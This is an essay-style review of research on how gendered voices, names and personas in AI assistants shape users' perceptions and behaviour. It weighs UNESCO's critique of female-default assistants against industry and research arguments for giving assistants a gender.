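# Gendered voices and personas in AI assistants, and how they affect people's behaviour

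## How people come to hear a machine as male or female

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, through speech (as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa do), text (as ChatGPT did at first) or both. Most of the ways a company can present an assistant suggest a gender, including the pitch of its voice, its name and its face. For years, companies usually presented their assistants as women. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) report in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* that the default voices of the popular assistants (the voices people hear unless they change the settings) were mostly female, and that around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice.

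Some critics argue that assistants presented as women do harm by teaching users to expect service from women. Defenders answer that gender cues help users, and others want voices that are neutral or at least varied. All of them assume that people hear a gender in a machine and behave differently because of it. There is good evidence that people hear a gender, but the evidence that it changes their behaviour is much patchier, and some of the best-known results are old.

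### Gender cues

A gender cue is anything that leads a person to perceive a machine as male or female. Pitch is the most familiar cue. In ordinary speech, men's vocal folds vibrate at about 85 to 180 hertz (vibrations per second) and women's at about 165 to 255, so most listeners will hear a synthetic voice at 115 hertz as male and one at 220 hertz as female. The ranges overlap a little, and listeners also use breathiness and the resonances of the throat and mouth.

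Names, pronouns, faces, bodies, jobs and manners also lead people to perceive a machine as male or female. In *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026) reviewed a decade of experiments with robots, avatars and assistants. Of the 43 studies that set an agent's gender on purpose, 27 used the voice, 27 the body and 12 a name. Some used obvious cues, such as pink and blue colouring or a pair of robots called "Mr. Robot" and "Mrs Robota", while others made subtler changes, such as altering the ratio of a robot's waist to its hips. The effect of a cue can differ between countries. Pepper, a humanoid robot of deliberately ambiguous design, may strike people in Japan as a boy and people in the West as a woman.

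A single word can lead people to hear a machine as male or female. Japanese has several words for "I", and speakers choose among them partly by gender. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) tested how people perceived ChatGPT when it used different ones. In both of the Japanese regions studied, people gendered each version much as the researchers expected. One form, *watashi* written in kanji, was supposed to be hard to associate with a gender, but people perceived it as somewhat feminine. The paper suggests ChatGPT's habitual politeness as a possible reason.

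An assistant's persona is the identity it presents, including its voice. Its character is the stable traits and values the model shows in what it says and does, whatever voice or name it has. Suppose a bank builds a telephone assistant on a language model, gives it a voice pitched at about 200 hertz, names it Clara and writes a line or two about Clara's past in the Leeds branch. Those choices make up the persona, and the bank could easily change them to turn Clara into Marcus. If the assistant plainly tells customers about a fee the bank would rather they missed, and does so both as Clara and as Marcus, that openness is part of its character. Persona and character overlap somewhat because manner is also a gender cue, so a curt Clara may sound less feminine than a gushing one.

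### Computers as social actors

The standard explanation for why this affects people comes from Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University. In the 1990s they proposed that people apply social rules, including gender stereotypes, to machines without meaning to. The theory is called "computers are social actors", or CASA. They argued that for nearly all of human history, only people talked or gave praise, so human brains evolved quick, automatic responses to those signals, and a computer that gives similar signals triggers the same responses. This doesn't require believing that the computer is a person, so Nass's group distinguished CASA from anthropomorphism, which they defined as a conscious belief that a thing has human characteristics.

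CASA predicts that people will carry their stereotypes over to machines. Two further ideas from social psychology address which stereotypes carry over and what effect they have.

People judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth is roughly whether someone is friendly and well-meaning, and competence is whether they can get things done. *Beyond the Machine* (Curșeu and Radu, 2026) uses these two traits to organise research on humanlike AI. It cites four experiments in which a humanlike body made robots seem warmer but did not significantly affect how competent they seemed. People tend to stereotype women as warm and men as competent, so a woman's voice should make an assistant more likeable but less credible as an expert.

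Role congruity is the fit between a speaker's perceived gender and the gender that people stereotypically associate with the job or topic. In theory, a poor fit should put the speaker at a disadvantage. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes a large recent test in which 4,300 people had live phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. Every agent ran on the same prompt and was randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, which isolated the effect of voice more cleanly than an experiment with human canvassers could. The paper reports that voice made no difference to persuasion on average, but that female-coded voices were penalized for taking positions at odds with gender stereotypes, while male-coded voices were not.

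### The 1997 experiment

Most later work goes back to a small study by Nass, Moon and Green (1997), in which a computer tutored 40 people aloud on one stereotypically male topic (computers and technology) and one stereotypically female topic (love and relationships). A second computer, with a different voice, then praised the tutor's performance. The voices were recordings of men and women. The experimenters removed every other hint of gender and did not mislead anyone about where the voices came from.

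The researchers tested three stereotypes. The first concerned dominance. Judging somebody else's work is assertive, and people tend to think better of a man who does it than of a woman. Participants gave the male-voiced evaluator more credit for its praise. The second stereotype was that a man's opinion carries more weight, and participants found praise more convincing in a male voice. The third was that men and women are experts in different subjects. Participants rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and relationships than the male-voiced one, and as less informative about technology.

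Voice alone was enough to elicit all three stereotypes. Afterwards, every participant told the experimenters that a male-voiced computer was no different from a female-voiced one and that stereotyping computers would be ludicrous. The result became famous in large part because these denials suggest that people stereotyped the computers without intending to or noticing.

Forty people is very few for an experiment with several combinations of voices. The voices were also recordings, so participants may have been reacting to the people who recorded them. Nass's group addressed this second problem fairly well in a later experiment with plainly synthetic voices, at 220 and 115 hertz, in which people still accepted the "male" computer's suggestions more often. The small sample called for replication by other researchers, which came decades later and has given the theory little support.

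### What replication has done to the theory

CASA's founders claimed that people's social responses to computers were automatic and universal, and that experience with computers would not wear them away. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating the original 1994 CASA experiment, which was about politeness. A computer teaches people some facts, tests them and then praises its own teaching. People then rate the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. If they treat the computer as a person, they should give it higher ratings when they answer on the same machine.

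In 1994, the average rating was higher on the same computer (5.6) than on the other one (4.5), with about ten people in each group. Heyselaar's study had 132 participants, and the average was 5.7 on both. A study that large would probably have detected an effect close to the original size.

Heyselaar suggests that CASA holds only while a technology is new, and that people could stop responding socially to chatbots and robots within a generation. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. It depends on dividing earlier studies into those that used new technology and found the effect and those that used familiar technology and did not, and the familiar group includes both a text chatbot from 2003 and robots from 2021. Heyselaar also raises another explanation, that people now assume all computers are connected, so participants may have been polite on both machines. The participants were 22.7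 years old on average, so the result is weak evidence about older adults, who may have formed their habits with computers in a different period.

The implications for talking assistants are limited, because the experiment involved neither voice nor gender. Heyselaar followed the 1994 procedure of stripping out social cues, even having the machine call itself "this computer" instead of "I". The claim that failed was that almost any computer will prompt social behaviour. A machine with a woman's voice and name supplies the cues that were missing. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should now ask which configurations of a computer turn it back into a social actor.

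*Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024) tested this more directly by updating the 1997 study. Jones and Zellou built a "TutorBot" with four of Amazon's synthetic voices, male and female, with either an American or a Castilian Spanish accent. Each of 85 American students heard ten facts about technology and ten about love and relationships, one set in a male voice and the other in a female voice. The students then took a recall test and rated the tutor from 0 to 100 on competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likeability.

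The gender of the voice had no significant effect on any of these, alone or in combination with the topic, but the accent did. Students rated the Spanish-accented voices as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful. This was probably not because they had trouble following the speech, since they remembered the facts about equally well in either accent and could read them on the screen. The students applied a prejudice about people to a machine, which makes it harder to explain the lack of a gender effect by saying that people have simply stopped treating machines socially.

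This only partly overturns the 1997 result. Jones and Zellou retested only one of the three stereotypes, the one about expertise, because their experiment had no second voice giving praise. Female voices were rated slightly more helpful on love and relationships, in line with the 1997 result, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The sample was again young, and 61 of the 85 participants were women. Jones and Zellou also cite work that does find gender effects with modern assistants, including a 2020 study by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likeable and less competent than a male-voiced one, which matches the stereotype.

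These results suggest that the original form of CASA, in which gender cues affect everyone automatically, is wrong. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which the cues affect some people on some tasks. The weaker version is much less useful for prediction because it does not specify in advance which people or which tasks.

### Chatbots without a voice

People can perceive a machine as male or female even when it has no voice. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, asked people to rate ChatGPT's gender on various scales and to give it a name. People tended to see it as male, but this reversed when the researchers drew attention to abilities that people associate with women, such as giving emotional support. Role congruity usually concerns whether a job fits a speaker's gender, but here people seem to have inferred the gender from the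 job.

Han and colleagues found in 2025 that people tended to perceive chatbots meant to be gender-neutral as male, as they do ChatGPT, though the chatbot's occupation could weaken this tendency.

How a machine expresses itself also affects whether people hear it as male or female. The best evidence comes from *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026). In October 2026, 1,060 American adults each held five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Before each chat, a short instruction told the model how masculine or feminine to seem, on a seven-point scale from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6). The instruction gave no examples of masculine or feminine writing, so the style was left to the model. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they rated each chat partner on the same scale.

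People's ratings generally matched the gender each model was told to play, though they judged the extremes as milder than the labels. Models playing feminine wrote longer messages, with words like "aww" and "sweetie". Those playing masculine wrote short, direct messages, and one participant described a "very masculine" Mistral as a "gym bro". Subject matter could also affect a rating, as when one person rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother".

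When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint of 3. This small lean agrees with the earlier findings about ChatGPT, but Fadaei and colleagues warn against treating it as the models' natural baseline, since the models were still following an instruction. The participants' task was also to judge gender, so the experiment shows that people can infer a gender from a few lines of chat when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted. Some were reluctant even when asked. One chose the midpoint and explained that "Both men and women can enjoy basketball".

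### Checking what people heard

In nearly every experiment on gendered machines, researchers choose a voice or a face that they regard as male or female and then measure something else, such as trust. The results are informative only if participants perceived the intended gender, and researchers often did not ask them whether they did.

Seaborn and colleagues examined 191 papers in full, from a search that ended in the summer of 2024. They excluded 54 of them (28.3%, which their abstract rounds up to a third) because the experimenters had manipulated an agent's gender without measuring how people perceived it. This omission may be more common than the percentage suggests, because the 191 include papers excluded for unrelated reasons. The final review covered 51 papers, slightly fewer than the 54 that hadn't measured perceived gender.

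The studies that did check perceived gender are hard to compare because they measured it in different ways. The reviewers counted 56 measures across 50 papers. Some experimenters offered only "male" and "female". Others used a single scale from masculine to feminine, on which a mark in the middle might mean both, neither or no idea. *A Cracked Mirror* uses a scale of this kind, so its score of 2.73 could hide a good deal of disagreement. Still others asked about traits such as warmth, which risks circular reasoning. If researchers treat a high warmth rating as evidence that people perceived a woman, they can hardly then claim to have discovered that people find female machines warm.

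Listeners do not always hear a voice as the gender its designers intended. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) describes an experiment with a feminine, a masculine and an ambiguous voice, which listeners rated from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine). The feminine and masculine voices scored 1.14 and 4.89, as intended, but the ambiguous voice scored 3.93, well over on the masculine side, and listeners disagreed about it far more than about the others. Without these ratings, the experimenters would have reported how people respond to an ambiguous voice when many of their listeners were hearing a man. Listeners more reliably hear clearly gendered voices as intended, but Mooshammer and Etzrodt note that people sometimes regard a female-voiced assistant as neutral or as something else.

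A null result is as hard to interpret as a positive one when a study doesn't check what gender participants heard. Jones and Zellou do not report asking their students this. Their American voices, which Amazon calls Salli and Matthew, are probably easy to tell apart, and the students most likely noticed the difference and did not care. One more item on the questionnaire would have shown whether they noticed.

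## The case against assistants presented as women

Critics of female assistants worry mainly that people who give orders to a woman's voice many times a day, and get cheerful answers however rude the orders, may start to expect the same from women. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, brought this argument to a wide public in May 2019 with its report *I'd Blush if I Could*. Later critics have added examples and proposed laws, but they still use much of UNESCO's reasoning.

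### The 2019 report

Mark West, Rebecca Kraut and Han Ei Chew wrote *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a report that UNESCO published with the German government and the EQUALS Skills Coalition, an alliance that promotes women's and girls' participation in technology. The title is a reply that Siri used to give when a user called it a bitch. In its summary of the report, EQUALS acknowledges that by April 2019 Siri was answering "I don't know how to respond to that" instead, but maintains that the assistant was still as submissive as when it was released in 2011.

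Most of the report is about education. It consists of a policy paper on the gap in digital skills between men and women and two "think pieces", only one of which concerns assistants. By UNESCO's figures, women and girls were 25% less likely than men to know how to use digital technology for basic purposes, about a quarter as likely to know how to program, and 13 times less likely to file a technology patent. West and colleagues used the assistants to illustrate what companies build when few women are involved. The technology journalist Sara Barker thought the report made a serious point, but in *Are AI assistants teaching girls to be servants?* (2019) she also called its use of female subservience "somewhat brazen".

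### From a default voice to a changed view of women

UNESCO's argument about assistants has five steps:

1. Companies present most assistants as women by default.
2. These assistants have an obliging manner and obey whatever tone the user takes.
3. They put up with insults, or even answer them playfully.
4. Because so many people use them, the public meets "woman" and "assistant" together over and over again.
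5. People come to expect real women to behave like assistants, and think worse of women who don't.

UNESCO had good evidence that voice assistants were female by default. Gülser Corat, then its director for gender equality, later said that over 90% of them had female voices, names and personas in 2019 (*Can artificial intelligence be unbiased?*, interview at the University of Bern, 2024).

Users also thought of the assistants as female, at least when they had women's names. In *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant in 39,123 online reviews and forum posts. "She" and "her" made up between 70% and 77% of the pronouns for Alexa, depending on the website, and 81% of those for Siri. For Google Assistant, they made up 37% in app reviews and 11% on Reddit, where most people wrote "it". Google Assistant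 also had a female default voice, but no human name. Three products are too few to separate the effect of a name from their other differences, but a female voice clearly wasn't enough to make most people write "she".

An obliging manner is harder to identify as feminine, because any assistant has to be obliging to be of much use, and one with a man's voice would take orders just as readily. According to a passage quoted in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, though, West and colleagues believed that companies had feminised nearly all assistants "in name, in voice, in patterns of speech and in personality". UNESCO objected to combining an obliging manner with a female voice. Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* quotes the UNESCO report's warning that, because most of the voices are female, they send a signal that women are "obliging,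 docile and eager-to-please helpers".

Abercrombie and colleagues tested whether the assistants' wording was feminine as well. They asked each of the three assistants 100 small-talk questions, such as "Do you have kids?", and measured how close in meaning the words in the replies were to a list of female words and a list of male ones, using a score on which 1 would be a perfect match. Alexa's replies scored 0.155 for the female list and 0.151 for the male list, and the gaps for the other two assistants were also tiny. This method detects words with gendered associations, such as "pink" and "handsome", but would miss deference almost entirely. Still, the results suggest that the assistants' femininity lay mostly in their names and voices.

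UNESCO based its claim that assistants tolerate insults on their actual replies. Joshi, in *UN Study Urges a More Gender-Equal Digital Space*, reports that the assistants almost never gave a negative response or called a user's language inappropriate, however cruel it was. These replies are direct evidence of how companies designed their products, but they don't establish how often people insult assistants or whether a female voice invites more insults than a male one.

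The evidence for constant repetition is the number of people the assistants reached. When the report came out, people were using Siri on more than half a billion devices and Alexa in tens of millions of homes, and UNESCO estimated that over a billion people knew the assistants' female personas. People therefore had plenty of opportunity to learn to associate women with assistants, but these figures don't show whether they did.

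The final step in the argument was a prediction. In a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald, Megan Specia quotes the report as warning that the more a culture equates women with assistants, "the more real women will be seen as assistants", and the more people will penalise women who don't fit. Corat stated the effect as a fact. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* quotes Corat as saying that the machines' "hardwired subservience" influences how users talk to female voices and gives women an example of how to respond to requests. These are different effects, one on how people treat women and one on how women behave, and evidence for either would not establish the other.

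A stereotype spillover is a change in how people see or treat human women or men, caused by dealing with a gendered machine. The practical part of UNESCO's argument depends on this effect, because without it a rude order to Alexa affects only the person who gives it.

Research on computers as social actors supports this case less than one might expect. In a 1997 experiment, Nass and colleagues found that people applied their existing stereotypes about men and women to computers. UNESCO's argument depends on influence in the other direction, from computers to people. Somebody could easily hear Alexa as a woman, treat it as a servant because of that, and still treat women exactly as before.

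### Whether the argument survives without proof

Other researchers soon used UNESCO's prediction as a premise. Abercrombie and colleagues, for example, state that designing assistants as young, subservient women can "lead to abusive, misogynistic behaviour in the real world", citing the UNESCO report. Their study measured pronouns and wording and did not test this claim. The passages of the report that UNESCO and the press publicised make the same prediction but cite no experiment to support it.

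Lima and Morisseau (2025) make the most thorough objection in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* They consider the concern about sexism legitimate, but find little evidence that bad behaviour towards assistants carries over into real life. They compare the concern to the one about violent video games, and researchers have since largely reassessed how those games affect players.

They also point out that people outside the companies know little about what users say to assistants. Amazon, Apple and Google don't release customers' conversations, so researchers have written lists of insults and recorded the assistants' replies, or shown people such exchanges and asked for their reactions. Neither method can show how often users insult assistants at home, or what they mean by it. Lima and Morisseau suggest that many of the insults may be playful. Amateur developers have published quite a few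 free add-ons that make Alexa insult its owner, which shows that at least some people enjoy such insults.

Lima and Morisseau's objection is stronger against UNESCO's argument about insults than against its argument about repetition. Even if every Alexa user were polite, millions of people would still give orders to a woman's voice every day, and that alone might lead them to associate women with service. Lima and Morisseau say much less about this possibility. The comparison with video games doesn't settle it either, because a player who shoots a monster knows that the act would be wrong outside the game, while asking an assistant to set a timer is ordinary behaviour that people have no reason to keep separate from the rest of their lives.

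Lima and Morisseau also describe how spillover could happen. Psychologists have found that exposure to sexist material can change what people regard as acceptable. In one study Lima and Morisseau cite, men who already held hostile views of women were more likely to defend existing gender roles after hearing sexist jokes than after hearing neutral ones. Someone who insults an assistant while alone has no audience, so they are unlikely to be reinforcing a social norm. But other people in the room may take an insult to a female voice as a comment on women, and they can't always tell whether the person is joking. A smart speaker in a family kitchen is therefore more concerning than an assistant on somebody's headphones. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the studies behind it were about jokes and sexist language between people.

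Critics can defend changing the default without waiting for proof of harm. Allison Gardner, a co-founder of Women Leading in AI, told the New York Times in 2019, "We are writing the standards now that will be used in the future". If people's habits with assistants are still forming, it is easier to influence them now than to undo them after a decade of research. The argument is weaker if the change has serious drawbacks, and companies have long maintained that users prefer female voices.

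One can also find it demeaning for a company to use a stereotype about women to sell a product, even if no customer treats a woman worse as a result. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* cites research that Americans see helpfulness as a feminine trait and authority as a masculine one. A company that gives its assistant a woman's voice because a woman seems natural in the role is using that stereotype. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, comes close to this view when it objects to the idea that assistants, "always available, ready to help and submissive", should be female by default. I think the word "reinforces", which both the project and UNESCO rely on, obscures the fact that a product can express a stereotype without making anyone believe it more strongly.

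### UNESCO's explanation

UNESCO argued that assistants were female by default because men had built them. Women made up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers, according to figures UN News published with the report. Barker also quotes a figure of 7% for women's share of information technology patents in the G20 countries, and an estimate by Silicon Valley recruiters that women often made up less than 1% of applicants for technical jobs in AI and data science.

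These figures show that few women worked on the technology, but not that this is why Alexa sounds like a woman. West and colleagues thought it "unlikely" that companies with more women in technical and leadership positions would make most assistants female, or have them apologise to people who abused them. Joshi's long extracts include their caution that the connection is "far from straight", and that family, education and consumer expectations also contribute.

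Abercrombie and colleagues found that Siri's default voice was female in 17 of 21 languages, including American English, and so presumably male in the other four. Apple chose all of these defaults, so a shortage of women at the company can't easily explain why they varied by language, though it might explain why nobody objected to the female voices.

The experts whom Joshi cites also disagree about what the men were doing wrong. Kathleen Richardson, who has written a book on the anthropology of robots, suspects that assistants modelled on women reflect a belief among some men that women are "not fully human beings". Tyler Schnoebelen, a specialist in language processing, attributes the sexist replies to oversight by teams with too few women. These explanations would require different remedies. Teams with more women might well catch an oversight, but managers who wanted a flirtatious assistant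 could still overrule the women they hired.

General progress towards equality may also not be enough to bring more women into the field. The report's other think piece describes the paradox that countries scoring higher on gender equality tend to have fewer women studying for advanced technology degrees. UNESCO's press text, on the GCED Clearinghouse website, gives the examples of Belgium, where women were 6% of information technology graduates, and the United Arab Emirates, where they were 58%.

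### What UNESCO recommended

UNESCO asked companies and governments to stop making assistants female by default and to explore a neutral "machine gender" for them. It wanted companies to program assistants to discourage gender-based insults, and governments to help women and girls acquire advanced technical skills. Real Homes' *Female AI voices on smart speakers reinforce gender stereotypes says study* also recommends that assistants announce at the start that the user is talking to a machine.

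Ending the female default follows most directly from the argument, since it would remove the pairing of "woman" and "assistant" on which the rest of the argument depends. Having assistants announce that they are computers would probably achieve less. In a 1997 study, people stereotyped a computer even though they knew it was one. Whether or not that result generalises, a reminder is unlikely to make a woman's voice sound less female.

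Lima and Morisseau think that making assistants rebuke their users could backfire. When people feel that someone is trying to control them, they sometimes do the forbidden thing more, a response psychologists call reactance. Lima and Morisseau cite a study of 1,486 Chinese students in which both men and women reacted badly to overtly positive portrayals of gender and found them patronising. This evidence is fairly indirect, because seeing a portrayal of women is very different from having a speaker tell you off.

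Their other objection to the rebukes is that an assistant that responds to an insult by explaining the harm of sexual harassment treats the insult as though it had a female victim. That can trivialise what happens to real women, and it reinforces the idea of the machine as a woman, which UNESCO wanted to weaken. An assistant could avoid the problem by declining to continue without presenting itself as the injured party.

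### Bias in what a model writes

UNESCO has since turned to a different problem, gender bias in the text that language models produce. It continued the discussion of gender and AI with a group of invited experts (UNESCO, 2021). In March 2024 it published a 20-page study of language models with the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), a centre under its auspices. *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (van Niekerk et al., 2024) examined which words OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 associated with each gender, and whether the models wrote about people of each gender positively or negatively.

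The 2019 report was about assistants' personas and how users respond to them, while the 2024 study was about what a model writes about women and men, whatever its name or voice. If the bank in the earlier example replaced Clara with Marcus, it would satisfy UNESCO's complaint about female defaults, but the underlying model would still describe women the same way. A company could also remove all bias from the text and still have it read aloud in the voice of an eager young woman.

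People often discuss the two problems together, which can make the evidence on assistants look stronger than it is. Evidence that a model writes stereotyped stories about nurses doesn't show that Alexa's voice changes anyone's opinion of women. The models in the 2024 study are also several generations old, so its measurements don't show how biased current models are. The general concern remains, though. Carmo (2026), in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, reports a warning from UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, that AI is reproducing old stereotypes, amplifying online abuse and leaving women out of important decisions.

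### Newer voices and the call for regulation

Research on personas has moved on from the polite household assistant. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied sexualised English-speaking voices on a popular commercial platform and found that a diverse group of listeners reacted differently to the male and female ones. They conclude that the voices reinforce social biases because they conform to a clichéd, heterosexual idea of what makes a voice attractive. The listeners' reactions are good evidence of how the voices come across, but it is still an open question whether the voices also strengthen biases. Answering it would require measuring how listeners regard other people.

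Other researchers are still studying how listeners perceive the assistants. Lozo (2025), in *Invitation to a Short Study on Artificial Voices*, recruited people for an online experiment on digital assistants' artificial voices as part of a PhD project at the University of Vienna.

The law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa wants governments to act now. Vijeyarasa's article *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse*, which the University of Technology Sydney published in January 2026, restates UNESCO's argument in stronger terms. It contrasts female assistants with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for helping doctors that had a male voice, and draws the lesson that "women serve and men instruct". It also cites several studies of how often people abuse assistants, and argues that female voices and playful deflections teach users that it is acceptable to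 command, insult and sexualise "her".

Vijeyarasa is more cautious about spillover than the article's headline suggests, calling it a risk that "we must seriously consider" and citing no study that measured it. Vijeyarasa also proposes that abusive conversations could cause harm by feeding back into AI systems and shaping what they produce later. The main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in 2016, which Twitter users taught to post racist and misogynistic abuse within 16 hours. Tay shows that users can corrupt a system that learns from them, but its output would have been just as abusive if it had been given a man's name.

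According to Vijeyarasa, existing law leaves gendered assistants mostly unregulated. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" and requires risk assessments for "high-risk" uses, but most assistants fall into neither category. The ban would cover only extreme cases, such as a voice assistant that distorts people's behaviour and promotes dangerous conduct. Canada requires gender-based impact assessments for government systems but not for private companies, and Australia has signalled that it will rely on its existing laws.

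Vijeyarasa wants legislators to classify gendered harm as high-risk, require impact assessments, and penalise companies that can't show they have minimised the harm. Vijeyarasa thinks voluntary codes haven't changed entrenched habits and better design won't either without enforcement. The proposal would not ban female personas, and the article accepts that some assistants help women, citing chatbots that have given young people in Kenya better access to information about sexual and reproductive health.

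A company could quite easily comply with such a law on insults by counting them and changing its assistant's replies. It would find it much harder to show that it had minimised an effect on women who never use the product, because there is no agreed way to measure that effect. Compulsory assessments might help if they obliged companies to share conversation data with researchers. Lima and Morisseau, who doubt much of the case against female assistants, ask for the same data, along with long-term studies of whether users who abuse an assistant go on to treat people the same way.

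## The case for giving assistants a gender

Companies that sold female-voiced assistants usually defended them by saying that customers preferred the sound. Researchers have since argued, more convincingly, that a gender makes a machine seem more human and that people respond more warmly to machines that seem human. There is decent evidence for both claims, but many of the experiments compare a female machine with a male one, so they don't show whether an assistant should have a gender at all.

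### What the companies said

Microsoft's explanation for giving Cortana, the assistant it introduced in 2014, a female voice is probably the most quoted. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that a female voice was "the stronger choice" for "a helpful, supportive, trustworthy assistant". Blakemore (2024), in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*, dates the remark to 2017, while the trade article *Voice Preference by Sex of the Evaluator* (2019) dates it to 2014.

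According to The Star's *Gender issue* (2017), Amazon said it had tested male and female voices for Alexa and that users preferred the female one. A year later Daniel Rausch, an Amazon vice president, said the company's research had found a woman's voice more "sympathetic" and better received. Neither statement came with details of how many people listened, what they heard or how strong the preference was. An Amazon spokesperson described the process somewhat differently, as a long series of trials to find the most "pleasing" voice, which Alexa's won. A voice can win such trials because of its clarity or accent, so the result is weak evidence about women's voices in general.

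Microsoft's marketing suggests another reason. In a 2014 blog post, *The Real Brains Behind Cortana*, the company called Cortana "your Girl Friday" and said it had modelled the assistant on real personal assistants. This makes some sense, because a familiar role gives people an idea of what to ask for. But it also means that Cortana's gender came from the job, which is the pairing of "woman" and "assistant" that UNESCO objected to.

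Some independent research supports the companies. IUPUI's *Alexa, Siri, Cortana* describes work by MacDorman, a researcher there. Women preferred female synthetic voices even on implicit measures, which infer a preference from people's reactions instead of asking for it. Men showed no implicit preference. Blakemore cites a 2020 survey in which most men and most women said they wanted a female voice on their smart speaker, so perhaps some of the men gave the answer they thought sounded better.

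Manufacturers of earlier talking machines had much weaker evidence. In the 1980s a higher-pitched voice took up more space on a microchip and so cost more, and The MIT Press Reader's *Bitching Betty Speaks* recounts that manufacturers paid the extra because of market research. Most of that research amounted to professional men's assumptions about which voice suited which job. An executive at National Semiconductor explained that talking supermarket scanners used only female voices because a male one sounded "just a little bit strange". Chrysler gave its 1983 cars a male voice after testers heard a female one warn them about low oil pressure. Amazon's trials may have been far better, but a press quote doesn't give enough detail to check.

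Abercrombie and colleagues point out that Apple told developers in its guidelines not to call Siri "she" or "he", and that Google advised those building on its Assistant not to gender what they made. Both companies used female default voices at the time. They seem to have wanted the appeal of a woman's voice without having to defend presenting the assistant as a woman.

### From a gender cue to a sense of company

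The researchers' argument starts from the fact that gender is one of the first things people notice about one another. A machine with a gender therefore seems more like a person. This increases what psychologists call social presence, the sense of dealing with someone instead of operating something. People who have that sense may then accept the machine's help more readily and become attached to it. (Defenders also expect them to trust it more and tell it more, which are separate claims with their own experiments.)

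In *The most human bot*, Borau, Otterbring and colleagues (2021) tested the link between a bot's gender and how human it seems. They ran five online studies, four of them preregistered, with more than 3,000 participants. They reasoned that people see warmth and feeling as essential to being human, and think machines lack both. Since people also stereotype women as warm and emotional, a female bot should seem more human.

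The team describes several measures of humanness in The Conversation's *Why is AI mostly female?* In one, participants moved a slider along a picture of human evolution, from ancient apes to modern humans, to show how "evolved" a bot seemed. Another version ran from robot to human. The team also asked which emotions people attributed to the bots, and used an implicit association test to check whether people link female bots with "human" more readily than they link male ones.

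Female bots scored as more human than male bots on all the sliders and implicit tests and on most of the emotion measures. Male bots seemed more human only on negative traits. This makes me suspect that the sliders partly measured how much people liked the bot, since "how evolved is this chatbot?" has no other obvious meaning to someone filling in a survey.

The last of the five studies concerned chatbots that gave health advice. Participants preferred the female chatbot because it seemed more human and more likely to consider their unique needs. This preference helps people if it persuades them to use a good medical tool. But a woman's name can't make an algorithm more attentive to a patient, so part of the benefit comes from a false impression. Borau and colleagues call the result an ethical quandary and suggest neutral or randomly assigned voices to resolve it.

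*Understanding the enhanced social presence of female virtual conversational agents* (Nickel and Meyer, 2024) reports two studies of customer-service agents, one using visual gender cues and the other using verbal cues. The studies split warmth into sociability (being friendly and likeable) and morality (being honest and fair). Female agents created more social presence because they seemed more sociable. Morality and competence did not explain any of the effect, and the kind of service made no difference. The customer's own gender mattered with the verbal cues but not with the visual ones, which is too inconsistent to justify giving men and women different agents.

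I think this result supports the defenders less than it seems to. If a female agent creates social presence because it seems friendly, a designer could try writing friendlier dialogue for a male or ambiguous one. Neither Borau's team nor Nickel and Meyer showed that making an agent female adds anything that making it friendlier couldn't.

A related argument is that gender helps when it fits the job. Grassini (2026) cites studies in which people accepted robots more readily when the robot's apparent gender matched the stereotype for its task, such as a feminine robot in healthcare or a masculine one in security. That could justify choosing a gender for a machine with one job, but it is little help with an assistant that does many, such as explaining a prescription and then a tax form.

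### Attachment and stereotyping together

*Hey Siri, I Love You* (Martin and Mason, 2022) reports five studies that provide the best evidence that people feel more attached to machines with a gender, male or female, than to machines without one. Staloch (2022) describes the studies in *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology*.

In the first study, which covered 9,767 Amazon reviews of robot vacuum cleaners, reviewers who called their vacuum "he" or "she" used more language of attachment than those who didn't. The other four studies had a total of 1,013 American participants. Owners of robot vacuums rated their feelings for the machine on a scale from indifference to love, and other participants described voice assistants with and without a gender. In an experiment on self-driving cars, people read about a car called Iris, Jasper or "Miuu", a name meant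 to be genderless, and rated how attached they felt to it.

In *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?*, Reese (2023) reports that participants said they would be less likely to buy a genderless voice assistant than a male or female one. They also felt more attached to the gendered versions, which seemed more human to them.

The same studies found more stereotyping. People said male assistants "got things done" and described female ones as "helpful". Martin and Mason think that applying gender stereotypes to a device makes it seem human, which in turn makes people fond of it. If so, a company can't easily keep the attachment without the stereotyping. Martin and Mason also point out that the companies get most of the benefit, while society shares the harm.

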